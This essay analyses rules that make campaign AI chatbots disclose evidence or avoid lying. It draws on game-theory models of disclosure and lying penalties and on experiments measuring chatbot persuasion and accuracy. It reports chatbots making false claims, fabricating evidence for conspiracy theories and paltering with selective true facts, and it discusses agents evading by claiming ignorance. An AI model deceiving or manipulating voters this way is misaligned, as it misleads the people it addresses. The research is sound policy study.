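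The campaign has evidence half the time. The strength of the evidence, s, is the belief it would give someone who had seen nothing else, and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the campaign discloses the evidence, voters' belief moves to s. If it hides the evidence, voters keep whatever belief they hold about a silent campaign, regardless of s. The campaign therefore discloses all evidence stronger than some threshold t and hides anything weaker.

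Voters who hear nothing must weigh two explanations. Half the time the campaign has no evidence, and their belief should stay at 0.5. With probability 0.5t it has evidence below t, which averages t/2. Their belief after silence is therefore

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5t) = (1 + t²) / (2(1 + t)).

With no costs, the campaign is indifferent between disclosing and hiding evidence at the threshold t, so this belief must equal t. The solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, so the campaign reveals 59% of the evidence it gets. This includes some mildly unfavorable evidence, because silence would look worse.

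A concealment cost of 0.1 makes hiding worth 0.1 less and lowers the threshold to 0.318, while a disclosure cost of 0.1 raises it to 0.518. Once the concealment cost reaches 0.5, the threshold is 0 and the campaign reveals everything. Kartik and colleagues note that one can model mandatory disclosure as an infinitely large concealment cost, though 0.5 is enough in this example.

| Campaign's cost | Threshold | Share of its evidence it reveals | Voters' belief after silence | Average voter accuracy |
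|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure cost of 0.1 | 0.518 | 48% | 0.418 | 55.2% |
| None | 0.414 | 59% | 0.414 | 55.2% |
| Concealment cost of 0.1 | 0.318 | 68% | 0.418 | 55.3% |
| Concealment cost of 0.3 | 0.146 | 85% | 0.446 | 56.0% |
| Concealment cost of 0.5 or more | 0 | 100% | 0.500 | 58.3% |

The last column averages accuracy over voters with different cutoffs. At a belief of 41%, for example, the 41% who back the challenger are right if he is sound, and the 59% who don't are right if he isn't, so average accuracy is about 52%. With no information, it would be 50%.

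Small penalties hardly help these voters. A penalty of 0.1 for concealment makes the campaign reveal nine percentage points more of its evidence but raises voters' accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The extra evidence is only mildly damaging to the campaign, and voters had already inferred something similar from its silence. They gain more when the campaign reveals its worst evidence, which takes a much larger penalty.

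### How a rival's disclosure changes the decision

Suppose the incumbent's campaign also has evidence about the challenger. To work out what the challenger's campaign will do, Kartik and colleagues use a theorem from their earlier work. If two people hold different beliefs, each expects new information to move the other, on average, toward his or her own view. This follows from Bayes' rule. Someone who thinks rain is likely also thinks the forecast will probably predict rain, and so expects a doubter who reads it to think rain more likely.

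Suppose the challenger's campaign has a concealment cost of 0.1 and holds evidence exactly at its threshold of 0.318. If it stays silent, voters' belief is 0.418, which the campaign knows is too optimistic. Now suppose the incumbent's campaign must reveal everything it knows. It has evidence half the time, and that evidence is independent of the challenger's. The challenger's campaign expects the incumbent's evidence to hurt the challenger more often than voters expect, so it predicts that their belief will fall to 0.401 on average. After the concealment cost, silence is worth 0.301, less than the 0.318 from disclosing, so the campaign discloses. Its threshold falls to 0.300.

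With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the same reasoning works in the opposite direction. If a campaign with evidence at the threshold of 0.518 stays silent, voters' belief is 0.418, which is too pessimistic. The campaign expects its rival's evidence to raise that belief to 0.434 on average, while disclosing would be worth only 0.418 after the cost. It therefore hides the evidence, and its threshold rises to 0.539.

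With no cost, voters who hear nothing hold the same belief as a campaign at its threshold. The campaign has no reason to expect new information to move voters' belief in either direction, so its threshold stays at 0.414 whatever its rival does.

Kartik and colleagues prove that these patterns hold in general. When concealment is costly, more disclosure by one sender leads the other to disclose more (strategic complements). When disclosure is costly, it leads the other to disclose less (strategic substitutes). This holds whether the senders are allies or opponents, because the result depends only on whether voters think too well or too badly of a silent sender.

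The zero-cost result holds for any sender who gains from every increase in the voters' belief. The other two results can reverse if the sender's payoff isn't proportional to that belief, as when a campaign cares only about getting more than 50% of the vote.

### How voters can end up worse off

When concealing evidence is costly, adding a second sender always helps voters, because they get its evidence and the first sender discloses more. If the cost is on disclosure instead, the first sender discloses less, and voters can lose more from this than they gain from the second sender's evidence.

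Kartik and colleagues give an example with two opposed senders, each of whom has evidence 80% of the time. The evidence either proves that the candidate is sound, proves that he is not, or puts the chance that he is sound at 70% or 30%. Disclosing it lowers a sender's payoff by 0.36. A single sender reveals both the proof and the weaker evidence that favor its side. When both senders are present, each reveals only proof in its favor and leaves the weaker evidence to the other, so neither reveals it. For voters with evenly spread cutoffs, average accuracy falls from 62.7% with one sender to 62.0% with two.

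Lowering the cost of disclosure can also reduce accuracy. If the cost is 0.38 instead of 0.36, there is an equilibrium in which one sender reveals nothing, the other reveals both of its favorable grades, and accuracy returns to 62.7%.

These losses are small, even though they assume large disclosure costs. Few campaigns would give up 36 points of vote share to avoid publishing a document. With a more plausible disclosure cost of 0.01 in the earlier example, a rival's full disclosure moves the free campaign's threshold by only about 0.002.

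### A mandate on one side

A rule that binds only one campaign makes that campaign's concealment cost so high that it reveals everything, and leaves the free campaign's cost unchanged. Kartik and colleagues assume the same cost for both senders in their main analysis and discuss sender-specific costs only in a footnote, so applying their model to a one-sided mandate is an inference. It is a fairly small step, because they derive each sender's best response to a rival whose disclosure policy is fixed, and a mandate fixes the bound campaign's policy.

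The free campaign's response depends on its own cost, not on the penalty its rival faces. A mandate on the rival leads the free campaign to disclose more evidence if it has a concealment cost, and less if it has a disclosure cost.

The free campaign responds more strongly when both campaigns may hold the same evidence, such as a voting record or a leaked memo. If the rival must publish any evidence it has, the free campaign can hide the evidence successfully only when the rival doesn't have it. In the example, this doubles the effect of either cost on the gap between the threshold and the voters' belief after silence.

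| Free campaign's cost | Threshold if its rival reveals nothing | Rival must reveal everything, independent evidence | Rival must reveal everything, same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure cost of 0.1 | 0.518 | 0.539 | 0.628 |
| None | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Concealment cost of 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.300 | 0.228 |

A mandate on one campaign can also make its rival reveal more, but only when the two may hold the same evidence. Kartik and colleagues prove that when two opposed senders may hold the same evidence and neither has any costs, each reveals less than it would alone. If neither campaign says anything about the challenger, voters must allow that the incumbent's campaign may be hiding good news about him, so the challenger's own silence counts less against him. When the two campaigns are equally likely to have evidence, the challenger's threshold is 0.5. A mandate on the incumbent's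 campaign rules out the possibility that it is hiding good news, and the challenger's threshold falls to 0.414.

The bound campaign's evidence usually matters more to voters than the free campaign's response. If the free campaign has a disclosure cost of 0.1, its rival previously revealed nothing, and the evidence is independent, binding the rival raises average accuracy from 55.2% to about 62.4%. The free campaign responds by disclosing less, raising its threshold from 0.518 to 0.539, but this lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Both effects would be smaller if the rival had already been disclosing voluntarily.

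A mandate can reduce accuracy, however, when it binds a campaign that rarely has evidence. In the four-grade example, suppose the rival has evidence only 25% of the time. Before the mandate, in the best equilibrium for voters, the well-informed campaign reveals both of its favorable grades, the rival reveals its conclusive proof, and average accuracy is 64.0%. If the rival must reveal everything, the well-informed campaign withholds its weaker evidence, and accuracy falls to 61.2%. If the rival has evidence 80% of the time, as in the original example, binding it raises accuracy from 62.0% to at least 66.5%. A legislature that wanted to inform voters would therefore do better to bind the campaigns that are best informed.

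*When you talk, I remain silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2021) offers some field evidence of this kind of retreat. It studies German private companies, which must publish much more if they exceed certain size limits. The paper estimates that companies just above the limits disclosed about 65% more than they would have voluntarily, after allowing for how many people looked up their accounts, while those just below disclosed 35% less. On these figures, a 10% increase in disclosure by regulated companies leads unregulated ones to cut theirs by about 5%.

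Breuer and colleagues attribute the cut to a different mechanism. Banks and credit bureaus can learn about a small company from the published accounts of similar, larger ones, so the small company has less need to publish its own. Opposing candidates are less able to rely on each other's disclosures, because a voter who learns how often Hale missed votes learns little about her opponent's attendance. Still, the study shows that a free party can respond substantially to a rule that binds only others.

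A bound campaign may also respond to the rule. The model treats the chance that a campaign has evidence as fixed, but a campaign decides what information to give its chatbot. If a rule requires the agent to reveal everything it has, the campaign can keep damaging files away from it. An official who later questions the agent would find that it had answered fully. A mandate therefore has to cover the information the campaign holds as well as what it gives its agent.

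### Which campaigns face which cost

Kartik and colleagues expect disclosure costs to dominate where providing information takes preparation or legal review, or reveals secrets to competitors. They expect concealment costs to dominate where suppressing evidence may lead to penalties or a damaged reputation, or where the law requires disclosure. They don't discuss campaigns, but their criteria suggest how different campaigns would respond when a rival must disclose evidence.

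Concealing evidence probably hurts an incumbent with a long public record, because reporters and opponents are likely to find whatever the campaign's AI agent leaves out, and the incumbent will have to answer for it in debates and at the next election. The same is true of a national party. If their rivals had to disclose evidence, these campaigns would probably become more open.

Disclosure is more likely to burden a first-time candidate with a small staff. The staff must collect the documents, have a lawyer check them and load them into the chatbot. Publishing internal polling or research would also help the opponent. Few reporters are looking for what the campaign leaves out. Such a campaign would tend to leave informing voters to a rival that must disclose evidence.

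An outside group formed for a single election has even less reputation to lose by concealing information, and it may want to protect its donors' names. Partial rules often fail to cover groups like this, so requiring candidates to disclose evidence could make these groups more secretive.

The risk of hiding evidence can also fall as the election approaches. In September, an opponent has weeks to find and publicize a hidden document, but on the last weekend there is little time left, and a scandal that breaks after the vote can't change the result. A free campaign that became more open in response to its rival's disclosures could therefore start withholding evidence again just as many undecided voters are deciding.

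## Penalties for lying that fall on one side only

In the disclosure models, a campaign can hide evidence but can't fake it. Real campaigns can also lie, and when they hold back, it is usually because they could be fined, be sued, or lose trust if caught. A partial honesty rule increases these penalties for the agents it covers but not for the others.

### Why claims inflate

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a sender who wants the receiver to believe something better than the truth, and who faces a larger penalty for a bigger lie. Suppose a mayor kept 60% of her promises, and her agent tells voters the figure. The penalty typically starts near zero and rises faster as the lie grows, so a small exaggeration carries almost none. The agent might claim 70%, but voters expect the exaggeration and subtract ten points. The mayor gains nothing from it, yet an honest report would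 hurt her, because voters would take 60% to mean 50%. An honesty rule that covered this agent would therefore do the same harm unless voters knew about it.

A mayor can't claim to have kept more than 100% of her promises, so one who kept 93% and one who kept 99% may both claim a perfect record, and voters can't tell them apart. Kartik proves that under any finite penalty, some senders with different records still make the same claim at the top of the scale. Very large penalties bring claims close to the truth. As penalties shrink toward zero, more senders make the highest claims.

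### How far an agent can afford to lie

An election is a yes-or-no choice, so a lie only has to be big enough to change the vote. Suppose a challenger's flood plan could save or cost the average household up to $100 a year, with every figure in that range equally likely. Only his agent knows the figure. The voter, who stands for the whole electorate, wants to elect him if the plan saves money. His campaign would pay up to $1 million to win, and each dollar of exaggeration costs it $10,000 in expected fines, lawsuits and lost trust, so it can afford to exaggerate by up to $100.

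The voter can protect herself by electing the candidate only when his agent claims a large enough saving. If she requires a claim of $100, the penalty for lying makes that claim worthwhile only when the plan really saves money. She is then right every time, even though nearly every winning claim is an exaggeration. If she requires only $50, candidates whose plans lose up to $50 can also win, and she is wrong in a quarter of elections. A rational voter wouldn't accept a smaller claim, because the average plan behind it would lose money.

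Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) show in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* that a range of such bars can persist in equilibrium, and argue for using the lowest as the benchmark. The table shows how accuracy in the flood example depends on the penalty and the bar.

| Penalty per dollar of exaggeration | Largest lie the agent can afford | Accuracy if she takes its word | Accuracy with the lowest rational bar | Accuracy with the best bar |
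|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $200 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $10,000 | $100 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| $20,000 | $50 | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| $100,000 | $10 | 95% | 97.5% | 100% |

At $5,000, the campaign can afford a lie that covers the whole range of possible plans, so the penalty achieves nothing. The voter would have been right half the time with no message.

The right bar depends on which penalty the agent faces. Suppose a rule raises the penalty to $100,000 for some agents and leaves it at $10,000 for others. The best bar is then $10 for a bound agent and $100 for a free one. If the voter mistakes a free agent for a bound one and applies the $10 bar, its candidate wins 95% of the time. If she mistakes a bound agent for a free one and applies the $100 bar, its candidate wins only 5% of the time. Either mistake lowers her accuracy to 55%. A skeptical voter who doesn't know which agents face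 the larger penalty can therefore be worse off than if all agents faced the smaller one.

### Two opposed agents, each with its own penalty

*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) adds a second sender who wants the opposite decision. Both senders know the facts and report at the same time, and each bears a penalty for its own lies whether it wins or loses. A parameter k sets how heavy the penalty is for each sender, and it can differ between them.

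In the model, a sender's "reach" is the most extreme claim it would be willing to make if that claim were sure to win. The "swing report" is the claim that would exactly offset the other sender's and leave the decision maker undecided. The "truthful cutoffs" mark where lying stops being worthwhile. Beyond them, the facts favor one side so strongly that the other side's penalty for a lie big enough to offset them would exceed its gain from winning. Both senders therefore report truthfully despite their opposed interests.

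Now the incumbent in the flood example also has an agent, with the same $10,000 penalty. If the plan saves $60, the incumbent's agent would have to claim a loss of more than $60 to win. The penalty for exaggerating by over $120 would outweigh the benefit of winning, so the agent admits the saving. The cutoffs here are a $50 saving and a $50 loss.

Between the cutoffs, both agents mix truth and lies at random, because a rival could beat any predictable lie with a slightly more extreme one. If the plan saves $25, each agent tells the truth half the time. When they lie, the challenger's agent claims a saving of between $25 and $75, and the incumbent's agent claims a loss of between $25 and $75. Because the two sides are evenly matched, Vaccari's decision maker follows the more extreme claim when they conflict. She wrongly rejects this plan 37.5% of the time. Averaged over all possible plans,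 she is right in about 83% of elections.

The example also shows a problem with this solution. Say the challenger's agent claims a $25 saving and the incumbent's agent claims a $30 loss. The voter follows the bigger claim and rejects the challenger. But the incumbent's claim must be false. If the plan lost $30, the challenger's agent would either have admitted it or claimed a saving of at least $30, since a smaller lie would incur the penalty without winning the election. The challenger's agent may well be truthful. By Bayes' rule, the plan has a 75% chance of saving money, so a voter who understood both agents would elect the challenger.

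Vaccari requires that a stronger claim always count as stronger evidence. Many real voters may reason this way, but here it conflicts with what the agents' strategies imply. The 83% is therefore the accuracy of a voter who responds to the size of claims, not of a perfect reasoner.

### When only one penalty rises

A partial rule raises k for only one sender. In a footnote, Vaccari covers the extreme case in which one sender can neither lie nor withhold information. The decision maker then listens only to that sender and learns everything. The other sender can't gain by lying, so it might as well tell the truth.

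Sanesi and Vaccari study penalties that are large but finite. They compare a single biased source with two opposed ones and find that the second source helps the receiver if the penalty for its lies is high enough. As that penalty rises, both sources become truthful except when the facts are almost evenly balanced. The first source changes its behavior even though its own penalty stays the same, because it has no reason to incur a penalty for a lie that can't succeed. This wouldn't restrain an operator that loses nothing by lying, such as an anonymous foreign group.

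Their analysis uses the same two-sender solution as the earlier paper and so has the same problem, but a simpler argument supports the conclusion about large penalties. Suppose that in the flood example the incumbent's agent faces a penalty of $100,000 per dollar and the challenger's agent still faces $10,000. A voter could ignore the challenger's agent and believe the incumbent's agent about whether the plan saves or loses money. The incumbent's agent would lie only about plans that save less than $10, so the voter would be right 95% of the time. If she rejected the plan only when the agent claimed a loss of at least $10, she would always be right.

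Sanesi and Vaccari also find that the sender with the higher penalty for lying can need a smaller counterclaim to overturn what its rival has said. In their main numerical specification, raising that sender's penalty never increases the size of the counterclaim it needs, and sometimes reduces it. A campaign bound by honesty rules would therefore gain credibility in return for its restraint, provided that voters know about the penalty and see both messages.

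Sanesi and Vaccari show that a large enough increase in the penalty helps, but not that every increase does. How large it must be depends on the case. A receiver who is skeptical enough can learn more from one biased source than from two. In the flood example, the voter with the $100 bar is always right when there is only one agent.

They also warn that better decisions for the receiver can lower total welfare, which includes the senders' gains and lying costs. In one of their examples, a lone sender's lies produce a net benefit because the sender cares so much about the outcome. This warning matters less for elections, where few people would count a campaign's pleasure in winning as a reason to let it mislead voters. It could matter if the outside group represented people with a real stake in the result.

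### When candidates change their policies

In the models so far, the candidates' plans have been fixed. In *Influential News and Policy-making* (Vaccari 2021), two candidates choose their policies knowing that a media outlet will later report on which of them is more competent. The outlet and the voter both want a competent winner but disagree about policy. The incumbent announces a policy first, then the challenger does, and then the outlet reports, facing a larger penalty for a bigger lie.

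If the penalty for lying is small, the outlet's support is so valuable that both candidates adopt its favorite policy. The candidates then differ only in competence, so the outlet has no reason to lie about it. The voter learns exactly who is more competent, but she is as badly off as the model allows because both candidates offer the outlet's policy.

A small increase in the penalty changes nothing, because the candidates still try to win the outlet's support. A larger increase can lead them to offer different policies, which gives the outlet a reason to lie again. The voter may make more mistakes about competence and still be better off, because the candidates offer better policies. Very high penalties push both candidates toward the policy she wants. In this model, raising the penalty never hurts the voter, but a small increase may waste the money spent enforcing it.

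The result depends on a single influential outlet whose support both candidates want. It doesn't apply to two campaign chatbots, each of which will back its own candidate whatever the policies are. It fits better where one well-funded outside group that could support either side runs the agent most voters hear from. Exempting such a group from an honesty rule could then affect what candidates promise as well as what voters believe.

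Voter accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of the candidates. In the model, when lying carries little penalty, the voter always picks the better of the two candidates, so her accuracy is perfect, but she has a poor pair to choose from. For the same reason, counting false statements before and after a law takes effect can mislead people about whether the law helped.

In Vaccari's model, an incumbent who could choose the penalty would set a low one, because the challenger moves second and can otherwise exploit whatever the incumbent has announced. A low penalty removes that advantage by forcing both onto the same policy. A challenger who could choose the penalty would set one that is better for voters, but still not good for them.

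### Fines for false advertising

Janssen and Roy (2019), in *Regulating Product Communication*, judge small fines more harshly. Two firms compete, and each knows whether its own product is high or low quality. Buyers can judge quality from prices and from advertising, which costs money and may be false.

With no fine, buyers ignore the advertising and judge quality by price. This works only if a low-quality firm earns enough at its low price that it doesn't copy the high-quality firm's price. To earn that much, it must make some sales even when its rival offers a better product, and those sales are a loss to society.

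A moderate fine makes advertising more believable, so high-quality firms start paying for it to compete. But low-quality firms are still tempted to copy them, and the wasteful sales continue. Society now bears the cost of the advertising as well, so low fines are worse than none unless advertising is too expensive for anyone to use. A high fine can end the wasteful sales, but only if truthful claims are cheap to make. If they aren't, high-quality firms can't cover the cost without charging more, and the best fine is zero.

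Much of this is specific to markets. Buyers in the model learn quality from prices whether or not there is a fine, so the fine never makes them better informed. Candidates have no prices, and voters may have no other signal of quality. The fine also applies to both firms, so the model doesn't describe a rule that binds only one.

The cost of making truthful claims matters in campaigns because a campaign bound by honesty rules may need lawyers to review its chatbot's answers. If the fine for lying is too small to make those answers credible, the campaign pays for the review and voters gain little.

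### When an agent claims not to know

A ban on false statements can also change the form deception takes. In *The Hidden Value of Lying* (Khalmetski, 2013), an adviser earns a commission if a client invests. The adviser may know that the investment is good, know that it is bad, or not know which. The adviser also feels guilt, which grows with the gap between what the client expected and got.

Guilt of this kind makes "I don't know" attractive to an adviser who knows the investment is bad. Suppose an outright lie would leave the client 90% sure of a good result, and a claim of ignorance would leave the client 60% sure. If the client invests either way, claiming ignorance causes two-thirds as much guilt as the outright lie. Some advisers who would never tell the outright lie will therefore claim ignorance.

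Banning explicit lies can lead advisers to evade instead by claiming not to know, because nobody can easily prove what an adviser knew. The ban helps clients by letting advisers who really know nothing say so, but it also leads more of the advisers with bad news to mislead them. Which effect is larger depends on how much the adviser stands to earn from the investment. The ban can also lead so many advisers to evade that clients stop believing anyone who claims not to know.

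Khalmetski finds that the harm disappears if advisers care only about material outcomes, so the harm depends on their guilt. Something similar could happen with a chatbot that feels no guilt, because the campaign behind it may lose more reputation when it leaves voters more badly deceived. Evasion also works only if the client would have invested without advice, so in an election it would help favorites, as silence does. Khalmetski's adviser has no rival, whereas an opposing campaign can sometimes supply the missing fact.

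### False words and false beliefs

In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) penalize the sender separately for lying and for deception. The lying penalty applies when a message departs from what the official language prescribes, and the deception penalty applies when the receiver ends up with a belief that differs from the sender's own.

The two penalties conflict because official language can mislead. State Senator Hale's official record for March, for instance, would read "voted against flood relief", although she wanted more of it. A penalty for departing from the record pushes an agent to repeat it even where it misleads, while a penalty for causing false beliefs pushes the agent to convey that she supports relief.

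Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas show the size of the conflict. In the table, the sender knows the candidate's quality exactly. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and so does the gap between the facts and the official wording. Exaggeration is measured in the same units, and uncertainty is the variance that remains after the receiver hears the message.

| Cost of false words | Cost of false beliefs | Uncertainty that remains | Average exaggeration |
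|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1 | 44% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 4 | 5% | 0.81 |

When there is no penalty for false beliefs, quadrupling the penalty for false words cuts exaggeration by three-quarters, but the receiver learns nothing more. When there is a penalty for false beliefs, raising the penalty for false words makes the message less informative. Raising the penalty for false beliefs makes the message more informative but also increases exaggeration.

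In this model, combining a very high penalty for creating false beliefs with some tolerance for false statements gives the receiver nearly full information with the lowest expected penalties for the sender. Bertomeu and Cheynel improve on this by adding a further penalty for messages that are both untrue and misleading. The sender's expected penalties can then fall almost to zero while the receiver still learns nearly everything.

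The receiver in this model knows how much the sender exaggerates and subtracts it, which is why so much exaggeration does no harm. Under a partial rule, voters would have to subtract different amounts for bound and free agents, and often couldn't tell which was which. Tolerating exaggeration is therefore riskier in a campaign than in the company reports that much of this research is about. The difference between false words and false beliefs applies to campaigns more easily, because it concerns a single message and doesn't depend on how many senders there are.

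### Setting the penalty and defining the lie

Rule-writers should weigh a penalty against what the lie can win. Suppose a campaign values victory at $1 million and the fine for lying is fixed at $2 million. If the authorities fine only one liar in ten, the expected cost of a lie is $200,000, so a lie that decides the race is worth telling. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $10 million or enforcement would have to improve. A fixed fine also gives the campaign no reason to choose a smaller lie. Victory is worth more to donors and parties when the seat decides control of a legislature, so a penalty that works in an ordinary race may fail there.

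Making honesty easier and less risky can have some of the same effect as penalizing lies. An election office could publish voting records in a form that chatbots can quote, and protect any campaign that quotes them accurately. It could also list the agents that face the penalty, so that voters know how much proof to ask of each agent.

A ban on false statements is the easiest rule to enforce, but it also needs to cover evasion. One option is to treat "I don't have information on that" as a false statement if the campaign's own files contain the answer. The heaviest penalties should fall on claims that are both false and misleading, such as a text that says Hale has never voted for flood relief. A text that says she has always supported relief is hard to reconcile with her March vote but gives voters roughly the right idea, so it deserves a lighter penalty or none. A penalty for false statements,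 however large, doesn't apply to an accurate text that mentions only the March vote, so the rule would also have to require the agent to mention the April vote.

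## Experiments on persuasive chatbots: what an agent loses by being accurate

In the models of penalties, agents lie because lying wins votes. If lies barely help a real chatbot persuade people, a campaign that obeys an honesty rule loses very little, even when its rivals are free to lie. Several large experiments have measured how much chatbots change political opinions and how many of their claims are true.

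### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report the largest of these experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average across versions of the experiment, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's side than people who had no such conversation. More than a third of the effect of talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later.

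The researchers tested how a chatbot's model, training and instructions affected its persuasiveness. Models trained with ten times as much computing power moved people about 1.6 points more. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The most persuasive of eight sets of instructions told the chatbot to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

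An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, judged 81% of the chatbots' claims accurate. But most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −10 to −16 points in the most persuasive models |
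| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Downloadable models: a second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Downloadable models: training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3, within chance | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information | −0.7, within chance | −2.5 |

Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose, but the false claims may not have caused the persuasion. The most direct evidence comes from a test in which the researchers told a large downloadable model to make information up. It made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The test was weak because the instruction added so few falsehoods. Across the rest of the study, though, chatbots that made more false claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

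A false claim therefore seems to persuade about as well as a true one. If so, an accurate agent loses influence only when it runs out of true things to say. David Rand, one of the authors, suspects that chatbots pressed to supply more and more facts eventually run out of accurate ones and start making things up (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much persuasive effect a chatbot would lose by being accurate. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points. It made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. A chatbot that dropped the inaccurate claims without replacing them would therefore lose about two points, or an eighth of its effect. It would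 still make almost 16 accurate claims, more than three times as many as the average chatbot in the study. The estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing instructions that differed in more than the number of claims they produced.

Loading a conversation with facts may not be the best strategy for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four newer models the same instruction in an experiment on immigration and the minimum wage. It made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4, which changed the positions of about 19% of participants with or without it. It cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13. A campaign using GPT-4.1 would therefore have had no reason to choose this instruction, which reduced accuracy the most in the British experiments.

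### Chatbots for real candidates

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during election campaigns, in a study that *Nature* also published in December 2025. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of two leading candidates. According to Vargiu and Nai, the chatbot was told to be respectful, keep to the facts and fit its arguments to the participant's preferences. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew it would try to persuade them.

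In the United States, 2,306 people took part about two months before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, where the researchers ran the experiment before the 2025 national elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

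The researchers also tested chatbots that could not use facts. Science in Poland reports that the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, which would leave only about two of the original ten points there. This suggests that an honesty rule could make a campaign's chatbot less persuasive if a lawyer who fears a fine tells it to avoid specifics and talk about values instead. On these figures, the campaign would lose far more influence that way than by checking its facts and continuing to use them.

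In all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the left-leaning one, even though the researchers had instructed both to be factual. The researchers again used an AI fact-checker, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference. Gordon Pennycook, who co-wrote the study, compares it to the finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information than left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai attribute it to imbalances in the information the models draw on.

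Whatever the cause, a neutrally worded accuracy rule would have required more correction from right-leaning campaigns using these models than from left-leaning ones. It's less clear that the corrections would have lost those campaigns votes. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot was both less accurate and less persuasive than the pro-Harris one. The comparison is imperfect because the two chatbots had to persuade different voters, but the extra errors evidently didn't give the pro-Trump chatbot an advantage.

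### When one side has the worse case

A direct test would have chatbots argue both sides of the same question, first allowed to lie and then required to tell the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with four experiments on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. A chatbot then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false, so the chatbot arguing for a theory nearly always had the weaker case.

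In one experiment the researchers let the ordinary version of GPT-4o invent evidence. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these two changes could be due to chance, so a chatbot that was allowed to lie was about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed gave much the same result.

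The researchers then repeated the experiment with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of plainly false claims dropped from 22.8% to 5.9% among those supporting a theory. It hardly changed among claims against a theory, because only 4.5% of those had been false to begin with. The chatbot arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, not measurably less than before. The chatbot arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points.

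Putting the two experiments together gives an idea of what a partial rule would do, depending on which side it binds.

| Who must be accurate | Fall in belief after the case against the theory | Rise in belief after the case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither chatbot | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Only the one arguing against | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Only the one arguing for | 12.9 | 4.6 |
| Both | 11.0 | 4.6 |

The side with the better case loses little or nothing by following the rule, which should reassure a campaign that worries about being the only honest one. But the public gains nothing if the rule binds only that side. Almost all the benefit comes from binding the side with the worse case, so two rules that each cover half of the agents can differ greatly in value.

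This is a problem for voluntary promises, because the campaigns most willing to promise accuracy will be those whose claims are already accurate, and the promise will change little of what their chatbots say.

The drop from 11.9 to 4.6 probably overstates what a dishonest campaign would lose. In about 15% of the conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to argue truthfully for the theory, it didn't try. It often argued the opposite, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the lost persuasion to these conversations, though on their own figures the share looks closer to two-fifths. A campaign would soon notice a chatbot that talked voters out of supporting its candidate, and would rewrite the instructions or change models. When the chatbot did make the case, it kept 64% of the effect it had when it could lie. A better estimate is therefore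 that an agent bound by honesty rules loses about a third of its persuasive effect when it has a bad case.

Conspiracy theories are also an extreme example, because the facts are almost entirely on one side. Most candidates have some facts in their favor and some against them. A bound agent working for State Senator Hale's opponent, who missed both votes on flood relief, would struggle on that subject but could steer the conversation to one on which his record is better. Over a whole campaign, the handicap should be smaller than a third for any candidate with a few such subjects.

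We also don't know how much of that third comes from the loss of lies. In the experiment that let the chatbot make things up, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average conversation. An instruction to be truthful may also make a chatbot hedge and concede points, and the hedging may make it less persuasive. The comparison can't settle this, because the researchers didn't assign accuracy at random, and some theories have more true facts that seem to support them.

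### Misleading people with accurate claims

Even when instructed to be truthful, the chatbot increased belief in mostly false theories. It chose suggestive facts, left out context and placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. A text that mentions only Hale's March vote against flood relief misleads in the same way.

A legislature that bans false statements can therefore remove only part of a misleading agent's influence. In these experiments, requiring the agent to say only accurate things removed between a third and two-thirds of that influence, depending on how one counts the conversations in which the agent gave up. Reducing the rest would take a duty not to mislead.

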